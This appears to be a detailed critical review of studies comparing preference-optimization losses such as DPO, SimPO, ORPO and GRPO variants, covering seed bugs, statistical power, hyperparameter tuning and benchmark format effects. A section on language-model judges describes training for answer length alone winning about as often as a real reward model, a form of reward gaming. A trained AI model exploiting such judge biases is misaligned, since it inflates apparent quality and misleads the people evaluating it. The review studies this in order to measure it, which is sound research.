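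A GSM8K score depends only on whether the final number is right and whether the scoring program can find it. It does not measure helpfulness or safety, and school math problems are unlikely to elicit harmful answers. The results show how well each algorithm teaches arithmetic in a required format. They are relevant to alignment only if losses that perform similarly on such a task also perform similarly when the preferences are about how a model should behave.

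### Eight methods at four sizes

Li compared SFT, four offline preference losses and three online methods. The online methods are forms of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each problem (four in this study) and training favours those that earn more reward than the group's average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes only the best online method, SGRPO. "Strict" and "lenient" are two rules for finding the final number in an answer.

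| | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, lenient | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
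| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – | – |

At 1.5B, SGRPO came first, 3.6 points ahead of SFT and 8.9 ahead of DPO. It took 84 minutes on two GPUs, while SFT took 14 minutes on one. At 0.5B, SGRPO was 1.5 points behind both SFT and DPO. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solves enough problems to learn from its own successes. There are no online runs at 3B or 7B, so the advantage has been shown at only one model size.

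The other two forms of GRPO did much worse at 1.5B, although their scores come from the first of three passes through the data. GSPO, which applies its loss to whole answers instead of single tokens, scored 39.6%. CISPO scored 5.2%, far below the untrained model. Its KL divergence became undefined during training, so the low score probably reflects a numerical failure rather than a weak method.

At 7B the ranking of the remaining methods nearly reverses, with SimPO moving from last to first and SFT from first to last. Li attributes the reversal to model size and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices.

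### Answer format and the reversal at 7B

The strict rule accepts a number only in the layout of GSM8K's reference solutions, while the lenient rule accepts any layout and normally takes the last number in the text. The untrained 3B model scores 52 points lower under the strict rule, which shows that it can solve most of the problems but rarely presents the answer in the required layout.

Whether training helped also depends on the rule. SFT and DPO improved the 3B model under the strict rule, but under the lenient rule SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered its score by 19 to 22 points. SFT has a further advantage under the strict rule because its training solutions already have the required layout.

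At 7B, DPO ranks first under the lenient rule and SimPO ranks fourth, only 0.7 points above SFT. SimPO's rise to first place therefore depends on the strict rule. Li acknowledges that format drives the reversal and credits SimPO with exceptionally well-formatted answers, because its strict score is 4.9 points higher than its lenient one. The gap could also arise if SimPO gives the right answer in the required layout but then keeps writing. Such a response can pass the strict rule and fail the lenient one, which picks up a later number.

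### The seed bug

A random seed fixes the random elements of a training run. Repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. In offline training, the main random element is the order of the examples.

Li discovered after the main experiments that PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data, had never received the seed. It used its default of 0 every time, so offline runs with different seeds were identical. For example, three DPO runs at 1.5B all scored exactly 51.18%.

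After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B, with three seeds each. Their ranking did not change, but DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. By luck, each original run had scored higher than any of the three that replaced it. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The paper gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points for this pair, but the usual small-sample formula gives 2.8.

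Nobody repeated the 7B runs after the fix, and these runs had at most two seeds per method, so each score effectively comes from one run. SimPO's lead over DPO under the strict rule is 2 points, or 26 problems, which is half the gap between the two DPO runs at 3B. Its 9.4-point lead over SFT is too large to attribute to variation between runs, but most of it disappears under the lenient rule.

The 7B runs also differ from the smaller ones in using LoRA. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li trained the 3B model both in full and with LoRA, and found no clear difference. The paper calls this a two-by-two design, but it has only three of the four cells, because full training at 7B was too expensive. Without the fourth, we can't tell whether LoRA affects the larger model differently. The abstract nevertheless describes the separation of the two effects as confirmed.

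### Twenty variants of DPO

The largest experiment trained the 1.5B model with 20 offline losses, five times each. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%. The averages ran from 38.2% for SimPO to 53.9% for ORPO, and 11 of the other 19 variants scored above DPO.

Li used a t-test to compare each of the 19 with DPO. The test measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation among repeated runs. The usual threshold allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. Over 19 independent tests, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each comparison needs a p-value below 0.0026.

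No variant was significantly better than DPO by this standard. ORPO was 4.1 points better (p = 0.013), and DPOP, a variant meant to stop the chosen answer from losing probability, was 3.9 points better (p = 0.019). The only significant difference was for SimPO, which was 11.5 points worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO and that loss functions are the wrong thing to work on.

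#### What five runs could detect

That conclusion requires an experiment that would have found a better loss if one existed. According to the paper, five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1 point. Going by its own standard deviations, the advantage would have to be much larger to be detected that often.

DPO's five scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, which is typical of the 20 variants. If a rival varies equally, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

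$$2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx 1.44 \text{ points}$$

With ten runs in total and a threshold of 0.0026, the measured gap must be about 4.3 times this standard error, or 6.2 points. A variant with a true advantage of 6.2 points would fail about half the time, because its measured gap is about as likely to be below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of success, the true advantage must be about 7.7 points.

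An advantage of 1 point would be detected in fewer than 1% of such experiments, and detecting it reliably would take about 150 runs of each variant. The experiment could therefore detect a large failure such as SimPO's, but had little chance of detecting the gains of a few points that inventors of new losses usually claim.

After the correction, ORPO's advantage over DPO is not significant, and its interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large improvement. To show that two losses are practically equal, an experimenter would have to choose a margin, say 1 point, and collect enough runs for the whole interval to fit inside it.

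Li compares the result with a 2018 study of GANs by Lucic and colleagues. GANs are image generators in which one neural network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. According to Li, most GAN variants did not significantly outperform the original under controlled conditions, although hundreds of papers had claimed otherwise. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about claims tested by the inventors themselves. It does not show that the DPO variants are equivalent, because finding no winner is weak evidence when the test would usually miss one.

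#### Evidence that the variants differ

A single test of whether all 20 averages could be equal uses the data more efficiently than 19 separate comparisons. Analysis of variance, the standard method, divides the variation between variants by the variation within them. The published averages and standard deviations give a ratio of about 11.5. If all the variants were equally good, a ratio above 3 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The ratio is still about 5 without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two weakest variants.

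The spread leads to the same conclusion. Twenty equally good losses with this much noise would differ by about 4.3 points from best to worst. The actual spread is 15.7 points, or 8.1 without the two weakest.

These calculations rely on the published standard deviations, which are hard to reconcile with the reported losses. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, which suggests that the seed bug affected them too. Identical training should produce identical models and, because the models answered without random sampling, identical scores. Yet every variant's scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.6, and the paper does not explain this variation.

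The repeated runs after the bug fix are more reliable, though there are only three per method. The worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. DPO's standard deviation was also smaller, at about 0.75 by the usual formula. With that much noise, five seeds would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points, which is still well above 1 point.

Some of the differences may arise because, on mathematics problems, models learn more from copying good solutions than from widening the gap between good and bad ones. ORPO includes an SFT term, DPOP penalizes lowering the chosen answer's probability, and SFT itself did better than DPO at this size. However, this explanation was formed after seeing the results, and Li found no pattern when grouping the variants by other features.

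### Settings chosen without a search

Li did not tune the losses. The shared learning rate was 0.000001, and the preference losses used a beta of 0.1. The paper describes the 20 variants' settings as each method's published defaults, but this is not true of SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2 and 2.5 for SimPO, at least 20 times the value Li used.

Beta determines how far the chosen answer must lead the rejected one to reach SimPO's margin, gamma, which Li set to 0.5. With a beta of 0.1, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 5. Its typical token would then be about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. In the four settings Meng and colleagues used, this factor is between 1.1 and 2.2.

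Ordinary pairs of answers never come near a factor of 150, so training keeps giving every pair almost the same weight. Suppose the two answers' typical tokens start out equally likely, and training makes the chosen answer's 2.7 times as likely as the rejected answer's. At a beta of 0.1, SimPO's weight on the pair falls from 0.62 to 0.60. At a beta of 2.5 and a gamma of 1.4, which Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3 Instruct, it falls from 0.80 to 0.25. Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO could degenerate without a weight that falls as the chosen answer gains a lead. The setting with a beta of 0.1 may well help explain SimPO's collapse at 1.5B, but it can't be the only cause, since the same setting gave the highest strict score at 7B.

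A single better set of defaults would not solve the problem either. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned each of 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter model and found that IPO's best learning rate varied tenfold across three tasks. Li replies that defaults reflect what developers do, and that tuning is unlikely to change the result because even the best variant was not significantly better. But ORPO's lead was 2.5 times the typical variation between runs, which is a very large effect by the usual standards, and it missed the threshold for significance because there were only five runs.

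### The claimed order of importance

The paper's main practical message is that model size matters most, followed by the "training paradigm" (online or offline), and then the loss function. The table compares the figures given for this ranking with the paper's results, in percentage points of strict GSM8K accuracy.

| Factor | Claimed effect | Effects in the paper's results |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | About 50 | 42 to 60 from 0.5B to 7B, depending on the method; 56 without any training |
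| Training paradigm | About 10 | SFT against DPO: equal at 0.5B, +5.3 at 1.5B, −7.4 at 7B |
| Online or offline | About 9 | SGRPO against DPO: −1.5 at 0.5B, +8.9 at 1.5B |
| Loss function | About 1 | DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B: 1.2 before the bug fix, 3.2 after; all 20 variants: 15.7 |

The 50-point difference between model sizes is real, but it is little evidence about training. Most of it already exists between the starting checkpoints, before any of the methods run. It also depends on the range of sizes chosen, in which the largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest. Li also changed the test, giving the 1.5B and 7B models eight worked examples in the prompt and the 0.5B model none. Under the strict rule, every method scores lower at 3B than at 1.5B.

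SFT used different data from the preference methods, so the figure for the training paradigm combines the effects of data and method. SFT's advantage at 1.5B could come from the reference solutions rather than from the method.

Li never derives the 1-point figure for the loss function. The closest match is the spread between DPO, IPO and KTO before the bug fix, which leaves out SimPO and most of the variants. The online results also contradict the figure, since SGRPO and GSPO differ in their loss and ended 18 points apart at 1.5B. It would be fairer to say that several common losses scored within a few points of one another with these settings, while some others did much worse.

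### Small differences outside the training task

Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems from mathematics competitions. Every model scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 points between SimPO and SGRPO on GSM8K. The models' averages on three general tests, which cover school science, everyday situations and pronouns, differed by only 0.47 points at 1.5B and 0.71 points at 7B. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task a model is trained for.

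The losses may have scored alike on the general tests simply because training on GSM8K barely changed those scores. The untrained 1.5B model averaged 59.3%, and every trained model stayed within 0.3 points of that. The same may be true of MATH, but the paper gives no MATH score for the untrained model. These results show that a short run on school mathematics has little effect on other abilities, but not that the losses would perform alike when the training data do change a model's general behaviour.

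### An earlier comparison on Mistral 7B

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) had already compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on broader data. CPO works without a reference policy and adds an SFT term. The team trained Mistral 7B on 63,000 preference pairs from general chat, starting from three checkpoints: the pretrained base model, a version after SFT, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The table gives the scores on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

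| | GSM8K, after SFT | GSM8K, pretrained | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA, after SFT | TruthfulQA, pretrained | TruthfulQA, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.6 | 36.0 | 33.6 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 68.2 |
| IPO | 31.3 | 19.9 | 38.1 | 41.4 | 52.3 | 67.0 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 45.9 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| CPO | 27.9 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 63.9 |
| Average | 31.1 | 33.1 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 66.5 |
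| Spread | 6.8 | 22.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

On TruthfulQA, changing the starting checkpoint moved the average by 22 points, while the losses differed by 3 to 5 points. This fits the idea that the loss matters less than the model. On GSM8K, the checkpoint moved the average by only 6 points, while the losses differed by 5 to 22. GSM8K seems unusually sensitive to the loss. Even in Meng and colleagues' tuned experiments, scores from one fine-tuned Mistral checkpoint ranged from 4.8% to 42.2%.

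The ranking also depended on the starting checkpoint. On GSM8K, IPO ranked second when training started from the SFT model but last, by 14 points, when it started from the pretrained base model. CPO ranked last from the SFT model and first from the instruction-tuned model. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by GPT-4, KTO and CPO matched the SFT model even without SFT, while DPO and IPO scored below it.

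Saeidi and colleagues concluded that KTO consistently beat the other methods from all three starting points. Their tables don't support this for the instruction-tuned model, where IPO had the best MT-Bench score (7.60, against 7.51 for KTO) and DPO had the best TruthfulQA score. They used a beta of 0.1 for every loss and, as Li points out, did not repeat runs with different seeds. Gaps of a few points in the table may therefore be noise, and IPO's poor result from the pretrained model could be due to the choice of beta as much as to the loss.

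## The same loss functions on several models

Li's runs used one family of models, one mathematics dataset and untuned settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) tuned the settings for eight offline losses and repeated the tuning on several models. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

The main results come from three pretrained base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model went through SFT on UltraChat, which has about 208,000 conversations, and then preference optimization on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 preference pairs covering creative writing, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Using the same data for all three makes the comparison between models cleaner than most.

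Of the eight losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, as pointwise. ASFT, for example, treats each answer as a separate good-or-bad classification problem. Cal-DPO fits the pointwise label less well, because it combines a DPO-style comparison with two terms that pull each answer's score towards a fixed target. KTO is not among the eight.

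In their original form, ORPO and ASFT combine SFT and preference optimization in a single stage and have no beta. To make them comparable to the other methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into its own stage, removed the SFT term from both losses and added a beta. In a preliminary test on the 8B model, before the beta was added, separating the stages raised ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%, while DPO scored 23.4%. In their tuned results, "ORPO" therefore refers only to the comparison term of the original loss.

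### Spread across losses and across models

The table gives the best score that each loss reached in its search, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

| | Type | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
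| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |
| Spread across losses | | 1.1 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Moving from the 3B to the 8B model adds between 10.2 points (ASFT) and 17.6 points (ORPO) on AlpacaEval 2. The average gain, 14.4 points, is larger than the spread across losses on either model. In Li's experiments, most of the difference between model sizes existed before training. Here the two SFT checkpoints differ by only about 5 points, and the 8B model then gained far more from preference optimization on the same pairs.

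The losses also differ more on the larger model. This is partly because the 3B scores are close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for differences. But the spread is also larger relative to the average score, at about 30% for 8B compared with 10% for 3B.

The comparison looks different when the two models are similar in size. The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with two pairwise and two pointwise losses.

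| | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 24.5 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 23.1 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| NCA | 23.2 | 21.5 | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Spread across these losses | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10.3 |

Switching from Mistral to Llama adds an average of 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, ranging from 0.7 to 4.6 depending on the loss. Switching from the two pointwise losses to the two pairwise ones adds 3.3. On Arena-Hard, switching models adds 2 points and switching loss types adds about 6, although SimPO does slightly better on Mistral than on Llama. For these two models, the choice of loss matters at least as much as the choice of model. Whether the model matters more depends on which models are compared, because two 8-billion-parameter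 models released several years apart might differ by much more than these two do.

A second set of experiments used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check without a judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B with the same eight losses and averaged the results over six tests. Scores ranged from 28.4% to 30.2% on the 7B model and from 30.8% to 32.8% on the 14B model, a spread of about 2 points on each. Doubling the model's size added 2.3 points on average. Both effects are small compared with the gain from preference optimization itself, which raised the SFT checkpoints' scores by 6 to 9 points with every loss.

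### Pairwise against pointwise losses

On the 8B model, the four pairwise losses are within 1.4 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could easily produce that much variation. All four are at least 3.6 points above the best pointwise loss. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

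Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the Llama results with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight losses pairwise and the other four pointwise. If the labels had nothing to do with quality, the real labeling would have a 1 in 70 chance (0.014) of giving the largest gap, so 0.014 is the lowest p-value this test can produce.

| | Pairwise lead at 3B | p | Pairwise lead at 8B | p |
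|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

At 8B, the real division gives the largest gap on all four measures, but these results are not independent because they come from the same eight models. At 3B, it gives the largest gap on two measures, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and Arena-Hard, neither of which corrects for answer length. With the correction, the lead at 3B shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5, so the pairwise models at that size may simply write longer answers.

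The test compares two groups of losses and doesn't show which of their features causes the gap. Pairs of losses that differ in only one way give better evidence. ORPO and ASFT both score an answer by its odds, but ORPO compares the two scores while ASFT pushes each one separately. At 8B, ORPO finished first and ASFT last. Gorbatovski and colleagues also put the scoring formula of AlphaPO, one of the variants in Li's study, into a pairwise and a pointwise loss and tested both on the mathematics problems. The pairwise version led by 2.4 points on the 14B model but by only 0.2 on the 7B model. With a formula from another variant, f-DPO, the leads were 0.9 and 0.3 points.

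The advantage varies across tests. At 14B, the pairwise losses scored 54% to 55% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 50% to 51% for the pointwise ones. On the easier GSM8K, which Li used, Cal-DPO scored highest of the eight. At 7B, Cal-DPO and ASFT averaged higher than SimPO across the six tests.

Unequal tuning could also explain the gap, because the number of settings tried varied between losses. On the Llama 8B model, the search covered 36 combinations of beta and learning rate for NCA, 18 each for DPO and IPO, and only seven for SimPO, all at one learning rate. But this should have helped the pointwise losses, which had at least as many attempts as any pairwise loss. The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tried, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap. DPO and IPO did best at the highest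 rate, so an even higher one might have widened it.

#### The proposed explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Suppose a model scores the two answers to one prompt at 1 and −1, and the two answers to another prompt at 5 and 3. The gap is 2 in both cases, so a pairwise loss treats the prompts alike. With beta at 1, ASFT pushes the first pair's chosen answer up and its rejected answer down with equal force (0.27), which leaves their average unchanged. In the second pair, it pushes the chosen answer up with a force of 0.01 and the rejected one down with a force of 0.95. Most of the training signal for that prompt therefore goes into lowering the average score, even though the model already ranks the answers correctly.

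According to this explanation, a model with plenty of capacity for its task can remove these differences between prompts and still learn the ranking. A model with very little capacity learns the hard cases badly under any loss. Pointwise losses should therefore fall behind only on tasks of medium difficulty.

A small simulation by Gorbatovski and colleagues fits this account. They trained tiny neural networks to rank pairs of numbers, after raising both numbers by the same amount for half of the prompts. Pointwise losses did worse than pairwise ones in networks with three hidden units, but hardly any worse in networks with one unit or more than four. Without the artificial shift, all the losses did equally well.

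The real experiments, however, don't measure difficulty independently of the results. The summarization task described below counts as easy and the 3B model's task as hard because the losses scored alike on each. Almost any pattern of gaps could be explained this way afterwards. A stronger test would remove the differences between prompts from a real preference dataset and check whether the pointwise losses catch up.

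### How much tuning is worth

The original ORPO and ASFT losses correspond to a beta of 1. On Llama 8B, tuning beta raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. Without this tuning, ORPO would have scored about 24.8% and ranked fourth of the eight losses instead of first. For comparison, Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat the best rival loss by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Choosing beta well for only one of two methods can produce a gap of that size.

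Tuning mattered even more when the 3B model was trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference summaries. Tuning beta added 7 points to ORPO's win rate and 43 to ASFT's. After tuning, seven of the eight loss functions won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%.

The best beta also depends on the model and the data. For DPO on general instructions, it was 0.01 on the 3B model, 0.003 on the Llama 8B model and 0.005 on Mistral. It was 0.05 for summaries and 0.05 to 0.1 for mathematics. Li used 0.1 throughout, as did Saeidi and colleagues. That value suits mathematics but is 10 to 30 times the best values for general instructions in these experiments. SimPO's best beta for mathematics was 20, which was the highest value tried and 200 times Li's value.

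These results are also a reason to re-examine SimPO's lead over DPO in the original paper. Meng and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues both trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues measured 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO, while Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 23.1% for SimPO and above 22.5% for DPO. DPO improved by more than 7 points and SimPO by less than 2. Meng and colleagues had not tried a beta below 0.01 for DPO, and the best value in the later search was 0.005. Other settings, such as the sampling temperature, may also have contributed. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) likewise found that SimPO, DPO and a length-normalized version of DPO perform similarly at their best settings.

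Luck inflates the peak scores somewhat, though, because Gorbatovski and colleagues picked the best run of each search by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they report. ORPO's three best settings averaged 25.7%, the lowest among the pairwise losses, and IPO's averaged 27.1%, the highest. ORPO's first place therefore depends on a single good run, and a developer who can do only a few runs might do better with IPO or SimPO. The advantage of pairwise losses over pointwise ones is more reliable, because even ORPO's average was well above the best pointwise average, 22.8%.

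### The four settings of the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues compared nine losses in four settings in 2024. The averages and spreads in this table cover all nine losses, and all scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO here is the original loss, including its SFT term.

| | Mistral Base | Llama 3 Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
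| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| Average of nine losses | 14.0 | 14.9 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| Spread across nine losses | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 17.8 |

In the Base settings, where Mistral and Llama had the same fine-tuning and preference data, switching the model changes the average by less than 1 point, while the loss functions differ by more than 11 points. Tuning probably inflates the spread across loss functions. Still, the small effect of the model agrees with the later comparison between Mistral and Llama.

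Moving from Base to Instruct has a much larger effect. SimPO scores 22.0% from Llama 3 Base and 44.7% from Llama 3 Instruct, a 22.7-point gap, larger than any spread in the table. The preference pairs changed along with the checkpoint, as they did in the DPO comparison between the same two settings.

In the Base settings, Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback's existing answers, which other models had written. In the Instruct settings, they kept the prompts but had each model's starting checkpoint write five new answers to each one. PairRM, a small ranking model, then scored the five answers instead of UltraFeedback's original judge, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected answers.

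The two checkpoints were 19.8 points apart before preference optimization. SimPO added 15.8 points to the weaker one and 18.7 to the stronger one, so most of the final gap existed at the start. The experiment can't show how much each model would have gained from the other's pairs. The pairs clearly have some effect, because the results improved significantly when Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to rank the new answers.

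The table also gives mixed support for the idea that pairwise losses are better. KTO, which is pointwise, scores below DPO in all four settings but above IPO in both Mistral settings. In all four settings, it also beats CPO, which combines a pairwise term with an SFT term.

#### The amount of fine-tuning data

More SFT data might have brought the Base checkpoints closer to the Instruct ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then ran each preference loss on every version with the settings they had already found. Models trained on 5% to 10% of the data (roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations) generally reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full set. Skipping SFT lowered scores much more.

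DPO and IPO did better than the other losses when fine-tuning data were scarcest, at 1% to 5%. Using a reference policy does not alone explain their advantage, since APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO also use one. The broader result suggests that more conversations of the same kind would do little to close the gap between the Base and Instruct checkpoints. Better or different data might do more. Meta has not published the full procedure behind its Instruct model.

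### Judges that reward length and style

Nearly all the instruction-following results above come from a language model judge, so a loss that makes a model more verbose could appear to make it more helpful.

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model being tested, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero and calculates the predicted win rate. This can reverse a ranking, as in the Mistral Instruct setting of Meng and colleagues, where CPO beats DPO on the raw win rate, by 28.8% to 24.9%, but loses to it after the correction, by 23.8% to 26.8%.

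The regression has no term for headings, bullet points, a confident tone or similarity to the judge's own style, so any advantage from these remains in the corrected score. If a longer answer is better because it contains more useful information, the correction may also treat part of that improvement as bias and remove it.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much a model could improve when trained for length alone. They trained Llama 7B with PPO on three kinds of task, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated judges then compared the trained models with the SFT checkpoint.

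| Win rate against the SFT checkpoint | Questions answered with web sources | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with a length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the reward model on all three tasks. The ordinary reward models also strongly favoured length. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, 2% of the reward gained in training remained for the web questions, 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions.

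On two of the tasks, however, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer texts than training on the length reward, but these texts won only about half of their comparisons. The judges were therefore not responding to length alone, and training for length had evidently changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. The experiment shows that a higher win rate does not prove that a model has learned what the preference labels were meant to convey, although it used an older judge without AlpacaEval 2's length correction.

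Answer length probably accounts for some of the pairwise losses' lead, which at 8B falls from 7.4 points on the raw win rate to 5.1 after length correction. Shared stylistic preferences could account for more of it, since GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to score MT-Bench answers. Its scores also placed every pairwise loss above every pointwise one at 8B, but Kimi may share some of GPT-4's preferences, and Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

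A program checks the final answers on the mathematics tests, so a judge's taste can't affect the scores. At 14B, pairwise losses score an average of 1.5 points higher than pointwise losses on these tests, and all four pairwise losses score above every pointwise one.

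## PPO and DPO crossed with five preference datasets

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained a model for each combination of two algorithms, PPO and DPO, and five preference datasets, so their results can show whether the data matter more than the algorithm. The comparisons so far can't show this because they changed the loss or the model while the preference data mostly stayed the same.

### The experiment

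Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, the SFT checkpoint built on Llama 2. Ivison and colleagues scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the six category scores. They first trained with DPO on 14 preference datasets, two of which are different scorings of UltraFeedback. They then repeated five of the 14 with PPO:

- StackExchange contains answers from question-and-answer websites, ranked by users' votes.
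- Chatbot Arena (2023) contains the choices of volunteers who compared the answers of two chatbots on a public website.
- HH-RLHF contains human judgements of which answer is more helpful or less harmful.
- Nectar is synthetic, with language models in place of human annotators.
- UltraFeedback is also synthetic. GPT-4 rated each answer on several separate qualities, and the average rating decided which answer was chosen.

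Each PPO run used a reward model trained on the dataset's pairs, and Tülu 2 then answered prompts from the same dataset. The larger datasets were cut to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. Chatbot Arena had only 20,465 pairs, so it differs from the others in size as well as content.

Each cell of the table gives the DPO score and then the PPO score.

| | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
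|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | 55.3 / 55.1 | 47.8 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 46.7 / 47.4 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 55.4 / 55.2 | 50.2 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 50.8 / 49.7 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.2 / 54.9 | 47.6 / 48.6 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 46.6 / 47.0 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
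| Nectar | 55.6 / 55.2 | 45.8 / 51.2 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 48.4 / 47.4 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 55.3 / 56.0 | 50.9 / 52.0 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 52.8 / 54.4 | 61.0 / 62.2 |

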